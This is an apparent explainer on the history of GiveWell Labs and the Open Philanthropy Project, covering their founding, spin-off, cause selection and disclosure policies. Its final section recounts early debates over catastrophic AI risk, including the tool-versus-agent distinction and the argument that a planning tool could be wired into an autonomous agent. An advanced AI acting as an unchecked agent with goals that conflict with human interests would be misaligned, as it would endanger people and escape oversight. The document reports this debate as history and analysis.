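# Open Philanthropy's blog in the GiveWell Labs and Open Philanthropy Project era, 2011–2017

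## What was GiveWell Labs, and how did it become a separate organization?

GiveWell Labs was a small research arm of GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, and it looked for good uses of philanthropic money in any field. It started in September 2011, took the name Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014 and became an independent company in June 2017. Most of its money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. During those years its staff explained in blog posts how they thought a very large donor should decide what to fund. The posts cover prisons, farm animals, immigration and geomagnetic storms, and also record how the group came to treat risks from advanced AI as one of its main priorities.

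Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell in 2007, before GiveWell Labs existed. GiveWell publishes a short list of charities backed by strong evidence, along with its full analysis, for individual donors deciding where to give.

### The 2011 launch

By 2011, two features of GiveWell's charity recommendations had begun to hinder its work, as Karnofsky (2011) explained in *Announcing GiveWell Labs*. GiveWell declared its focus areas in advance and disqualified any charity outside them. It also had to recommend charities without knowing whether a recommendation would bring in a thousand dollars or a million, so it could only recommend groups able to use almost any sum productively. This ruled out groups seeking a fixed amount for a single project, however good the project was.

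GiveWell Labs would drop both constraints. GiveWell planned to spend about 25% of its research time on the new arm over the coming year and the rest on its existing work on international aid charities. Donors had committed at least $1 million before anyone had picked a project.

Four days later, in *Why GiveWell Labs?*, Karnofsky (2011) added a second motive, which was to make GiveWell useful to people who give seven figures. GiveWell influenced more $100 donors than $10,000 donors, but far fewer than 100 times as many, so the larger donors supplied most of the money. People who gave more than $1 million a year generally wanted to fund whole projects, and GiveWell had nothing to offer them.

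Karnofsky admitted that a funder open to everything gives up the contacts and experience of a specialist, and may end up giving on whims. He thought the opposite mistake was worse. A newcomer cannot tell which field holds the best opportunities, and the choice of field may matter more than anything that comes after it. He also hoped that a "low-touch" approach, in which the funder supplies money and little else, would reduce the need for expertise. That hope faded. By April 2016, as Karnofsky (2016) reported in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, the project had hired three full-time specialists, each for a single cause, and a fourth was about to start. (He had allowed in 2011 that specialization might come gradually.)

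### Good Ventures and the change of audience

Cari Tuna was a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal* when she came across GiveWell, around the end of 2010. In a guest post on GiveWell's blog a year later, she recalled reading about it in a book by the philosopher Peter Singer and meeting Karnofsky through a mutual friend. She joined GiveWell's board in April 2011, five months before GiveWell Labs launched. That December, Good Ventures gave $500,000 and $250,000 to GiveWell's two top-ranked charities.

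It is a little unclear whether Tuna and Moskovitz prompted the creation of GiveWell Labs or GiveWell was already planning it. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, a 2011 meeting with the two donors led to its creation. Karnofsky's two launch posts do not name Good Ventures, and in a paper for an August 2012 board meeting, GiveWell stated that it had been considering project funding as early as February 2011, independently of Good Ventures. That was only a couple of months after Tuna and Karnofsky met, so the date does little to settle the question. Probably GiveWell already wanted a wider scope, and Good Ventures gave it the means to devote much more than 25% of its research time to it.

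The two organizations made the arrangement public in June 2012. In *GiveWell and Good Ventures*, Karnofsky (2012) wrote that they would "act as a single team" wherever their interests overlapped. They would share one list of priorities and divide the work. If someone brought Tuna a funding request in an area that GiveWell was managing, she would pass it on to GiveWell without evaluating it herself. They would try to share confidential material, and they interviewed some job candidates together. GiveWell was planning to move to the San Francisco Bay Area, partly to make working together easier. The two remained legally separate, and each kept full authority over its own money. If they could not agree, each would go its own way, though this had not yet happened. Karnofsky wrote that such arrangements were rare, possibly because they were a bad idea.

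GiveWell abandoned the 25% plan within a year of the launch. In *Recent Board Meeting on GiveWell's Evolution*, Karnofsky (2012) reported that the old method had reached diminishing returns, that most of GiveWell's research had become "experimental" in some way, and that it was no longer useful to separate GiveWell Labs sharply from the rest of GiveWell's work. GiveWell was also considering directing more of its outreach to major funders. Until then, its audience had been people who gave $250,000 a year or less.

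In 2011, Karnofsky expected to raise money for the new arm's projects from GiveWell's smaller donors as well as from major philanthropists. The focus narrowed to a few major philanthropists with the partnership. *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* (Karnofsky, 2017) simplifies this history somewhat by describing the project as aimed at them "from the beginning."

### The objections of 2012

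Some of GiveWell's followers disliked its change of direction. Karnofsky (2012) answered them in *Objections and Concerns About Our New Direction*, a week before announcing the partnership.

One worry was about neutrality. GiveWell had only ever recommended unrestricted gifts, which a charity may spend as it likes. Now it was considering restricted funding for particular plans, which it might help write. An evaluator that ranks its own projects against other people's may be tempted to favor its own. Karnofsky promised to keep the two kinds of recommendation visibly separate, and said he would still prefer unrestricted gifts and might never recommend restricted ones.

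Karnofsky considered restricted funding because of GiveWell's experience with charities. GiveWell had found many promising health interventions but few charities that concentrated on them. When its staff asked organizations what they would do with more unrestricted money, most had no clear answer and tried to find out what GiveWell wanted to hear. Karnofsky suspected that funders were already setting the agenda. He also gave the example of UNICEF, where a donor might find an excellent team working on one intervention, give to that team and let it decide how to spend the money. Such a gift is formally restricted but has most of the virtues of an unrestricted one, and nobody would discover the opportunity by asking UNICEF's general representatives what they needed.

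Other critics told GiveWell to "stick to our knitting", meaning global health, where it had a reputation and good data. Karnofsky replied that people valued GiveWell for its approach, since nobody considered its staff global health experts. He thought global health looked like the most promising cause so far, but he could not be confident of that without examining the alternatives. He expected GiveWell's growing staff to spend at least as much time on global health as before.

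The hardest objection was that GiveWell would have to rely on intuition in fields where results are difficult to measure, such as "meta-research", the attempt to improve how research works. Its decisions might then become less systematic and less transparent. Karnofsky conceded the risk, but answered that GiveWell had long told other philanthropists to be systematic and transparent, and that its case would be weak if it managed this only in the easiest field.

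These are decent replies, though the one on neutrality, a promise to present the two kinds of recommendation separately, does little about where researchers will want to spend their time. The post also doesn't address an objection that turned out to matter more, that GiveWell was coming to depend on one donor. The board discussed this in August 2012, when Karnofsky reported that GiveWell would not become a consultant to Good Ventures and would write guidelines to protect its independence. In October 2013, GiveWell wrote in *Balancing support from Good Ventures vs. individuals* that both parties agreed the foundation should not provide too large a share of GiveWell's support, and GiveWell capped its requests to the foundation at 20% of its operating budget.

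In August 2015, *Change in our Fundraising Policy for the Open Philanthropy Project* (Hassenfeld, 2015) kept the 20% cap for the work on top charities but raised it to 50% for the newer project, which had grown to about half of GiveWell's operating expenses. Ten months later, Hassenfeld told the board that he expected Good Ventures to pay all of the project's costs, according to *June 2016 GiveWell board meeting* (Rice, 2016), an outside observer's rough transcript of the published audio.

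### A new name, and later a new blog

GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project on August 20, 2014. In *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, Karnofsky (2014) explained that "open" meant both that the staff were open to many possible causes and that they were open about their work. He gave two reasons for the change. GiveWell and Good Ventures ran the project as partners and wanted a name that belonged to neither. GiveWell also wanted to start separating the project's brand from its own, because the work was becoming "extremely different" from finding evidence-backed charities for the global poor. Good Ventures' *Introducing the Open Philanthropy Project* gives the same reasons and presents the new name as a way to communicate better, with no change in process.

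The Open Philanthropy Project had a name, a logo and a basic website, but it was not yet a separate organization. Everyone who worked on it was formally part of GiveWell or Good Ventures, and its posts continued to appear on GiveWell's blog.

In March 2015 GiveWell wrote that the project's contacts would search for its staff online, land on GiveWell's site and get the wrong idea of what the project might fund. A full website for the project was planned, but it was delayed. *GiveWell — Open Philanthropy Project Website Construction* (2015) describes a January 2015 Good Ventures grant of $56,250 to cover half the cost, and gives April or May as the launch date. In its September *Open Philanthropy Project update* (2015), GiveWell hoped to launch the site by the end of the year.

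The blog followed at the start of 2016. The project's last full post on GiveWell's blog, a list of suggestions for individual donors, is dated December 23, 2015. In the next item there, a notice titled *New post on the Open Philanthropy Blog* (2016), GiveWell announced that the project's content now had its own blog and pointed readers to the newest piece, *America's Recently Heralded Urban "Crime Wave" May Already Have Peaked* (Roodman 2016), which examined recent crime figures and is dated February 2, 2016.

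Open Philanthropy's *Blog Posts* archive runs from 2016 back into 2015 with no visible break, and the site also holds posts from 2011 and 2012. Staff later copied these over from GiveWell. The copies carry a note that the post first appeared on the GiveWell Blog and that "we" may refer to GiveWell as a whole, as it often does in posts from 2012.

### The 2017 separation

In March 2016 a reader of GiveWell's blog asked whether GiveWell and Open Philanthropy would stay in one organization. Karnofsky replied in the comments that they would for now. He hoped this would change within a year but did not commit to it. The official target for the separation was the end of 2016. GiveWell missed it because, Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, the work was more complex than the staff had expected. Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy was outgrowing GiveWell. In June 2016, according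 to Rice's transcript, each had 15 staff of its own and they shared another eight, but Open Philanthropy accounted for two-thirds of the expenses. The grants it recommended rose from under $20 million in 2015 to over $100 million in 2016.

Karnofsky argued that the two groups should separate because they would not choose to merge if they met for the first time in 2017. They used different criteria, and most staff already worked on only one side. Potential grantees familiar with GiveWell misunderstood what Open Philanthropy wanted. He also worried that Open Philanthropy's much more debatable work could hurt GiveWell's reputation for thorough, uncontroversial research. In its own account of the sale, GiveWell also wanted to preserve its mission and make its brand clearer. At least one director feared that GiveWell would lose momentum without the part where it had invested the most effort. Hassenfeld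 answered that most of GiveWell's big donors did not know Open Philanthropy existed.

Because the project was not a legal entity, GiveWell separated it by selling it to a new company, Open Philanthropy Project LLC. The company's five managers were Moskovitz, Tuna, Karnofsky, Hassenfeld and Alexander Berger, a senior member of the project's staff. Tuna, Karnofsky and Hassenfeld also sat on GiveWell's board, so GiveWell excluded them from the discussions and votes on the sale. Four other directors, Tim Ogden, Rob Reich, Jake Gibson and Phil Steinmeyer, formed a sub-committee to negotiate the terms. GiveWell hired outside lawyers and a valuation firm.

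On April 25, 2017, the directors without a conflict of interest unanimously approved the main terms of the sale. The price was $2.65 million, which the board judged to be fair market value for assets that included intellectual property. Ogden and Sarah Ward, GiveWell's director of operations, then settled the final agreements. The sale closed on May 31, and the organizations became separate on June 1. Fifteen employees moved to the new company, including Karnofsky, who gave up his post as co-executive director of GiveWell and left Hassenfeld in sole charge.

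A limited liability company (LLC) is a common form for a business but an unusual one for a philanthropy. The main alternative was a private foundation, which would have made contributions to the running costs tax-deductible but limited the time staff could spend on opportunities outside 501(c)(3) organizations, a class of tax-exempt charities under American law. Before the split, the project had already recommended an investment in Impossible Foods, a maker of plant-based meat, and support for housing advocacy by a group that was not a 501(c)(3). Karnofsky could imagine going further and recommending contributions to candidates for district attorney who favored criminal justice reform.

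But he expected the company to operate much like a nonprofit. It would employ the staff and recommend grants, which Good Ventures or other charitable vehicles would pay. If it made any profit within three years, the money would go to GiveWell's top charities. One drawback for outsiders was that the company would no longer file the public tax forms that nonprofits file.

After the separation, GiveWell and Open Philanthropy still shared an office, at least until the lease ran out in March 2019, and Open Philanthropy planned to donate GiveWell's space. About nine GiveWell employees continued to provide some services to the new company, and Hassenfeld expected to spend 10–20% of his time on it. Tuna and Karnofsky stayed on GiveWell's board.

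### People on both sides

The precautions for the sale look sound. The people with an interest in the buyer neither deliberated nor voted, and the sub-committee had independent advice on law and price. But recusal has limits when the whole leadership has a conflict, and both of GiveWell's executive directors were on the other side of the deal. The remaining directors had to bargain with the company of a couple whose foundation was a major supporter of GiveWell, and whose support they hoped to keep. Probably no one else would have bid for the project, which also makes its "fair market value" hard to define.

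Outsiders cannot check much of this. GiveWell normally publishes audio of its board meetings, but it cut more than 55 minutes from the March 27 recording, largely because the directors were discussing the separation (*Clear Fund Board Meeting*, 2017; the Clear Fund is GiveWell's legal name). It did not record the April 25 meeting (GiveWell, 2017). In both cases it cited confidentiality obligations and published detailed minutes, though it redacted the term sheet from the April minutes (GiveWell, 2017). That October, the board reviewed earlier Open Philanthropy transactions that had raised actual or apparent conflicts of interest, but GiveWell redacted the outcome from its *Minutes for the October 30, 2017 Meeting of The Clear Fund* (2017).

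The record is weaker on what happened to the board afterwards. Gibson and Steinmeyer had resigned by June 6, 2017, mainly to bring the board down to a manageable size, according to GiveWell's *Minutes for the June 6, 2017 Meeting of The Clear Fund* (2017). Reich (2019) resigned in February 2019 and in his letter described the spin-out as "a nonprofit giving birth to a for-profit entity". Hassenfeld wanted a board of five. Another departing director objected to the plan in a letter that GiveWell (2019) published, pointing out that Hassenfeld and Karnofsky would hold two of the seats. Hassenfeld replied that he understood the concerns and agreed that the board had to play a serious role in governance, but the plan went ahead. GiveWell's *Changes in Board Membership (April 2019)* (2019) lists the five members as Ogden, Tuna, Karnofsky, Julia Wise and Hassenfeld. The three people GiveWell had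 excluded in 2017 for conflicts of interest were now a majority of its board, and Ogden was the only remaining member of the sale sub-committee.

None of this shows that anyone abused the position, but it does mean that the careful separation of interests lasted for only one transaction. The critic Hoffman, in *GiveWell*, had asked for a more permanent separation. He saw a massive conflict of interest in GiveWell advising Good Ventures with the foundation's own institutional interests in mind, and wanted the two to make their decisions more independently. The split partly achieved this by giving each organization its own money, staff and governing body. The overlap in leadership has since shrunk, but GiveWell reports, in a page updated in December 2025, that Tuna still sits on its board and Hassenfeld on the other organization's. The Open Philanthropy Project dropped "Project" from its name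 in 2019 and became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, by which time it had more donors besides Good Ventures.

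## How did it choose causes, and how much of its reasoning did it publish?

GiveWell Labs spent about two years working out which fields to look in before it recommended much funding. In May 2012, GiveWell described how it thought most large foundations operated. The donor or president picks a few broad areas, such as American education or the environment, "from the heart". Staff then talk to people in those fields, write a strategy, find grantees and evaluate them. GiveWell found little to criticize in the staff's work, but it complained that philanthropists asked the fewest critical questions about the choice of area, which it guessed explained most of the variation in how much good they did.

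GiveWell proposed "strategic cause selection", in which a donor would list all the causes they might work on, then choose by potential impact and by how little other philanthropists were investing. In *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes*, Karnofsky (2012) wrote that he knew of no established philanthropist who did this explicitly, though he thought many had picked excellent causes anyway. Of the 82 foundations his team had looked at, two worked on nuclear non-proliferation, one worked on biological threats, and none worked on any other potential global catastrophe except climate change.

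His own first list had four priorities: global health and nutrition, scientific research, meta-research and global catastrophic risks. He left out animal welfare because GiveWell's staff were mainly interested in helping humans. Sixteen months later, the new method had put factory farming on the shortlist despite that preference.

### From projects to causes

GiveWell first looked for the best charities, and in 2011 GiveWell Labs began looking for the best projects. In May 2013, GiveWell shifted its focus to causes. It defined a cause as a set of problems or opportunities whose people and organizations are likely to interact, and which require overlapping knowledge to evaluate. For example, someone who knows the malaria field can more easily judge any malaria project, but that knowledge is little help in judging an open science project.

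The staff came to this approach through experience. In 2012 they tried to evaluate the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence. They already knew its work well, but they still had to survey the other funders in its field to get a basic sense of its situation. In less familiar fields, their opinion of a project swung with each new piece of information.

They had also come to think that a cause could use money even if it had no projects ready for funding. A funder might have to commit to a cause for several years before good proposals appeared. GiveWell acknowledged other ways to give well, such as backing outstanding people in any field, but thought this hard to do systematically beyond one's own network.

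### Three depths of investigation

A shallow investigation took about 20 hours and covered what the problem was, what a funder could do about it, and who else was working on it. A medium-depth investigation covered much the same questions but took about three months. In *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013), the transcript of a phone discussion with four people interested in comparing causes, Karnofsky said that a shallow investigation involved interviewing two or three people and a medium one about 30.

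GiveWell had published three shallow reports by May 2013, on climate change, migration within countries and near-Earth asteroids. Berger, who led this work, hoped to finish about one a month. He beat that target, and Karnofsky (2013) reported a total of ten in *GiveWell Labs Update (September 2013)*. There was only one medium-depth report, on open science, with two more nearly finished. GiveWell had hoped to give the longer studies to consultants but had not found suitable ones.

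For the next step, deep investigations, Karnofsky (2013) wanted a program officer for each cause who would work on it full-time and get to know its people and literature (*Deep Investigations of New Causes*). But he could not spare any of his generalists and had nobody ready to hire. In the meantime, he proposed that the team learn by hiring possible program officers as consultants and making grants of around $100,000 with much less vetting than usual. Fifty such projects would cost $5 million, less than 1% of what he expected Good Ventures to give in its lifetime. He expected many of them to teach the team little, and reserved the right to stop following up on them.

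The September update named seven candidates for this treatment:

- labor mobility, meaning looser restrictions on immigration
- geoengineering research
- criminal justice reform
- factory farming
- open science
- malaria control
- the history of philanthropy, together with journalism about it

The seven causes did not include AI. Karnofsky had chosen them partly for what the team could learn, and he did not claim they were the best. He was not confident that he would still favor them a year later.

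### A worked example: asteroids

Open Philanthropy's *Detection of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2013) is one of the first three shallow reports. The subject suited a 20-hour study because astronomers had already counted most of the dangerous objects.

*What is the problem?* NASA had found every near-Earth asteroid more than 10 kilometers across, the size that probably killed the dinosaurs, and 93% of those more than 1 kilometer across (911 of an estimated 981). To estimate the remaining danger, scientists combine how often asteroids of each size strike, what share of them nobody has tracked, and how many people a strike would kill. In 2010 the US National Research Council put the result at 91 deaths a year. This is a long-run average. In almost every year nobody dies, and very rare disasters make up much of the total.

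A funder could donate to the B612 Foundation, a nonprofit that was trying to raise $450 million for a space telescope to catalog 90% of asteroids larger than 140 meters. A funder could also lobby governments to pay for a telescope, but the staff had no idea what lobbying would cost or how likely it was to work.

*Who else is working on it?* Congress had told NASA to find 90% of the asteroids over 140 meters by 2020. The National Research Council thought that even a 2030 deadline would require $50 million a year, and NASA was getting about $20 million. The staff still concluded that NASA and Congress were not ignoring the problem. This looks right in hindsight. According to NASA's inspector general, the agency had rapidly expanded its program by 2014, and a 2022 mission changed an asteroid's orbit, though shortages of staff and money could still hold the work back.

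By a rough calculation from these figures, if the telescope removed all of the remaining risk for 50 years, it would prevent about 4,550 expected deaths, at about $100,000 each. This overstates the benefit, since finding an asteroid does not deflect it. Berger estimated in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2025 that well-studied health programs can save a life for around $5,000. Asteroid work is therefore poor value if only present-day deaths count. The case for it has to rest on what a catastrophe would do to later generations, which the annual average leaves out.

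GiveWell warned readers that it worked on these reports for a fixed time and did not vet them as thoroughly as its charity recommendations.

### From reports to a ranking

The three questions correspond to criteria the organization still uses. In Open Philanthropy's *Cause Selection*, *importance* means how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, and how much good a breakthrough could do. *Neglectedness* means how little attention the problem gets from others, especially major philanthropists. *Tractability* means that a funder has clear ways to contribute to significant progress. Staff looked for causes that were strong on some combination of the three but had no formula for combining them.

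Berger (2014) showed how this worked in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*. He began with a 1 in 700,000 chance per year, or about 1 in 7,000 per century, of an asteroid causing a possible global catastrophe. Astronomers had tracked 93% of the asteroids that large and found none on course to hit the Earth in the next few centuries, which reduced the risk to about 1 in 100,000 per century. Asteroids were also less neglected than most catastrophic risks, though more tractable. Large volcanic eruptions worried him more because their chance was up to 1% per century, but nobody could prevent them or predict them well.

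Berger put biosecurity (protection against pandemics and biological weapons) first. The threat was credible, and he knew of only one American foundation working on it. But the US government had spent about $5 billion on it in 2012, so the cause looked neglected only if he focused on private funding. He partly discounted the government's spending because he thought a philanthropist might influence how it was used. Yet he treated NASA's far smaller spending on asteroids as a sign that the field was crowded. Biosecurity probably still deserved its place because the danger was so much larger, but the comparison shows that the criteria left a lot of room for judgment.

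Colleagues could also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Berger was inclined to defer to the majority of AI researchers, who did not seem worried about powerful autonomous systems. Karnofsky added a note to Berger's post saying he found AI considerably more promising, because the stakes justified work even with a low chance of making a difference.

In March 2015, GiveWell published a full ranking of catastrophic risks. Biosecurity ranked highest, followed by a tier containing geoengineering, geomagnetic storms, AI and work that cut across several risks. Asteroids were in the lowest tier. A reader asked what "somewhat conjunctive" meant in the summary. Karnofsky replied that it described scenarios in which several specific things had to happen together. He added that for the most uncertain risks, this was most of the information the staff had for comparing likelihoods.

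In the 2013 phone discussion, Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley, and others urged Karnofsky to study the long-run effects of different causes. He agreed the question was very important but doubted his team could make progress on it. He would not drop a promising, uncrowded cause because of a rough calculation about the distant future. He preferred to ask how crowded a cause was, since this was "a very answerable question". This was a reasonable use of limited time, but it risks giving the most weight to whatever is easiest to find out.

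The organization now gives significantly more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability than in its early years, according to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*. Berger writes in a 2025 article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review that neglectedness also counts for more. He explains that chances to make progress open and close unexpectedly, and that some causes advanced when the staff had expected them to stay stuck. Coefficient Giving offers housing as an example. The organization began funding campaigners for looser zoning rules in 2015, and ten years later California legalized apartment buildings near frequent public transport.

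In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger also writes that many of its best grants became possible only after staff recruited a founder or helped create an organization. A 20-hour study is unlikely to find such an opportunity. But concluding from successes that tractability matters less relies on a biased sample. Biosecurity is evidence against that conclusion, because by Berger's account most of the reforms that seemed necessary after COVID-19 have not happened.

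### Hits-based giving

Karnofsky named the project's attitude to risk in *Hits-Based Giving*, a post that Coefficient Giving dates to April 4, 2016. He borrowed the idea from businesses such as venture capital, in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. Open Philanthropy would support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if its expected value (the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities) was high enough. On this view, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 early deaths is worth the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

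His evidence came from history. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick, a philanthropist and feminist, funded early work on the contraceptive pill. There was no clear reason beforehand to expect either to succeed. Strong evidence also usually takes a long, well-funded effort to produce, so a donor who insists on it will mostly support ideas that others have already explored.

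This is a good argument against requiring strong evidence everywhere. It says much less about how to choose among the many ideas that lack it. Karnofsky's examples are successes that people remember, and they do not reveal how many similar bets came to nothing. A donor who expects one hit in ten grants should behave very differently from one who expects one in a thousand. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to measure the rate and offered $1,500 to whoever carried it out. (Wildeford took the policy to be that 90% of grants would have no impact. Karnofsky had only described how much risk he would accept in a single grant.)

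In October 2013, Karnofsky had already written of moving away from GiveWell's "historical insistence on deeply investigating all grants before they're given". By 2016, trust in well-informed people had largely replaced published evidence, in stark contrast to GiveWell's charity research. The ideal grant was one that a specialist was excited about and could defend when Karnofsky asked about its weaknesses. He also declined to put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest or "echo chambers", because the people who best understood a neglected idea would often be friends of the staff. Careful questioning may well catch bad grants, but outsiders cannot see how often it does.

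The current version of the policy, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, is more cautious. Staff suspect that their estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and they see this as a practical reason to favor safer grants. They also want clear goals from grantees, record forecasts, and check them later. The hits they list include a 2017 grant to David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work on protein design. Baker was already a leader in the field, so the grant was less of a long shot than the ones Karnofsky had in mind. The misses include research on gene drives against malaria, which has advanced the science but has not yet saved lives.

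### From transparency to openness

At the launch in 2011, Karnofsky wanted readers to be able to judge the team's thinking with "as little need as possible to have trust in us". In *GiveWell Labs*, he planned to publish the sources of the team's ideas, detailed notes from noteworthy conversations, a full list of the proposals it considered and full details from its in-depth investigations, withholding only what had to stay confidential.

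For a few years, Open Philanthropy published much of its reasoning. Staff released notes from nearly all their conversations with experts. The notes from a discussion with Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, even cover competing definitions of the term (Open Philanthropy, 2013). The asteroid report ends with a list of questions staff had not answered.

Publication fell behind because the team put investigating first. By March 2015 it had completed many shallow and medium-depth investigations without writing them up, so readers saw the ranking of catastrophic risks before they could read much of the research behind it.

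Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, made the retreat official that September. Near-complete disclosure suited GiveWell, he wrote, because GiveWell existed to make recommendations to the public. It did not suit a project whose mission was to give as well as possible and share what it learned. He listed several costs:

- *Time.* Two blog posts on the risks of advanced AI had taken more than 70 hours of his own time, and they gave only a broad outline of the case.
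- *Controversy.* Opponents of a grantee could use published plans to anticipate its moves, and some might harass the staff. On AI, the project risked looking alarmist to some people and obsessed with technology to others.
- *Staffing.* Program officers used to write one document both to recommend a grant and to explain it to the public. Now other employees wrote the public version separately.

Open Philanthropy explained in *Why We Don’t Write in Detail About Every Grant* that it would no longer publish an in-depth write-up for every grant. Until then, most grants had come with one. Karnofsky also started using "openness" and "information sharing" more often than "transparency", which he thought implied completeness. The project kept its public grants database, its annual reviews and some conversation notes. In rare cases it would delay publishing even a grant's date, amount and recipient.

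The drawbacks of publishing were real, and the project still published more than any other funder Karnofsky knew of. His account of the benefits is less convincing. He wrote that the general public offered few helpful criticisms because the project could not explain its full case to them, and that most useful feedback came from the communities that knew each subject best. Explaining less will not improve the public's criticism, and experts in a small field may hope for a grant from the funder they are advising. Only five months earlier, Karnofsky had accepted a greater risk of echo chambers in order to find hits, and outside readers were one of the few checks on that risk.

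## Why did it decline to back AI risk work in 2012, and what had changed by 2015?

In 2007, admirers of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence introduced Karnofsky to the argument that advanced AI could endanger humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded the institute, a small American nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its staff feared that a machine far more intelligent than people would pursue goals that conflicted with human interests, and they wanted to work out how to build a "Friendly" one whose goals would be compatible with those interests.

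By June 2010 several people had asked GiveWell about donating to the institute. In GiveWell's post *Singularity Summit*, Karnofsky answered that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he did not think the institute was a strong choice for donors.

### Pascal's Mugging

In the comments, a reader asked whether even a small reduction in the risk of human extinction wouldn't do more good than any charity that helps people alive today. Karnofsky agreed with this, taken literally, but he hadn't heard of a project that he was convinced would reduce the risk by a worthwhile amount. He was also wary of "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your money and promises an astronomically large benefit in return. You don't believe the stranger, but if the promised benefit is large enough, multiplying it by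 any probability you can honestly name gives a result that favors paying.

Another commenter, Nick Beckstead, objected that people often act reasonably on small chances. A vote in a swing state might have a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and it can still be worth casting. Karnofsky replied that small probabilities didn't bother him in themselves. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion early deaths if he had high confidence in the figures. He objected to relying on stories so vague that he had no sense of their probability, except that it was very low.

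Beckstead suggested setting a floor for probabilities that are hard to estimate. For example, you may not know the chance that the copper market will boom in 30 years, but you can be sure that it is at least one in a thousand. Karnofsky answered that he couldn't name any floor for the institute's chance of success, though he accepted that someone who put it above 0.01% should reach a different conclusion. So their disagreement was less about the general puzzle of tiny probabilities than it seemed, and more about whether the institute's plans were at all plausible.

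### The conversation with Jaan Tallinn

In May 2011, Karnofsky discussed those plans with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the institute. Dario Amodei, later one of Open Philanthropy's scientific advisers, joined the call. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) records that Tallinn put the probability of humanity dying in an AI disaster in double digits and compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei thought this assumed too much, because there might be no bomb, or the steps that looked like defusing it might be the most likely to set it off. Karnofsky said the work was a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use.

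The more important exchange came in emails over the following week. Karnofsky proposed an AI that worked like Google Maps. The user would state a goal, and the program would display a plan that the user could follow, ignore or revise by changing the constraints. Tallinn replied that such a system would be unstable, because someone could connect it to a trivial "master" program that kept asking it for plans and carrying them out. Karnofsky wasn't worried about this. He wrote that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you hook the car up to it, which is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person."

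### The 2012 critique

Once GiveWell Labs launched, GiveWell could no longer say that the institute was outside its scope. In May 2012 Karnofsky explained at length, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, why GiveWell still did not plan to recommend it. He posted the critique only on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality popular with the institute's supporters, because he thought everyone interested would see it there. GiveWell endorsed the conclusion, but the arguments were his own.

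He began by supposing that the institute designed a Friendly AI, believed its argument for the machine's safety was airtight, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check it. Karnofsky still put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if anyone then switched the machine on. The designers might express their values wrongly in mathematics, or express them correctly and find that the values themselves led to disaster. The machine might also have a faulty picture of the world that nobody noticed until the machine had already changed a great deal. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and adjust them, and this plan allowed no tests.

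He thought there was a safer approach, which the institute had ignored. It depends on a difference in the last step of a program's instructions:

- **Tool AI** calculates which action would best achieve some aim, given the data it has. It then summarizes the calculation for the user, including the action's likely effects and the best alternatives.
- **Agent AI** makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

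Google Maps is a tool in this sense. It scores possible routes and shows the best one, and it has no aim that tricking the driver would advance. Karnofsky believed that nearly all software worked this way, or easily could, because programmers can separate the calculation from what is done with the result. He thought a very intelligent tool would be extraordinarily useful, and that people could use it to develop a safe agent through experiments. The institute assumed that advanced AI would be an agent. He concluded that if the institute's work had any effect, it would make extinction more likely.

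Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theory, so it would be better to work on stopping people from launching unsafe agents.

Karnofsky also doubted that the institute's ideas would apply to the AI that people eventually built. They seemed to need a sudden jump from specialized programs to a machine better than humans at everything, whereas he expected gradual progress to transform the world first. He put the chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant at over 90%. (This is a separate estimate from the earlier one, which assumed that the distinction did matter.)

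He was less troubled by some of the usual objections, such as that advanced AI might be too far off to matter or less powerful than the institute imagined. If those had been the only objections, he would have found the institute's case strong.

The rest of the post was about the organization:

- It had few impressive endorsements. The two famous supporters people mentioned to him, Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, did not seem to share its specific views.
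- It had not tested itself by trying for achievements that outsiders could recognize, such as a commercially useful innovation.
- Its staff and supporters seemed to believe, without good evidence, that they were unusually rational.
- It spent most of its time on things other than AI or safety theory.
- In 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

Karnofsky thought giving the institute less money would probably serve its mission better than giving it more. But he considered reducing extinction risks a promising cause, and suggested that donors who cared about it set money aside for other organizations.

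### The replies

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and accepted much of it. He agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or wrong in ways the institute had never clearly explained. In a longer public reply, he wrote that the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements and that its effectiveness was improving quickly. He also pointed out that tools alone would not solve the problem, because even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh could still build an agent.

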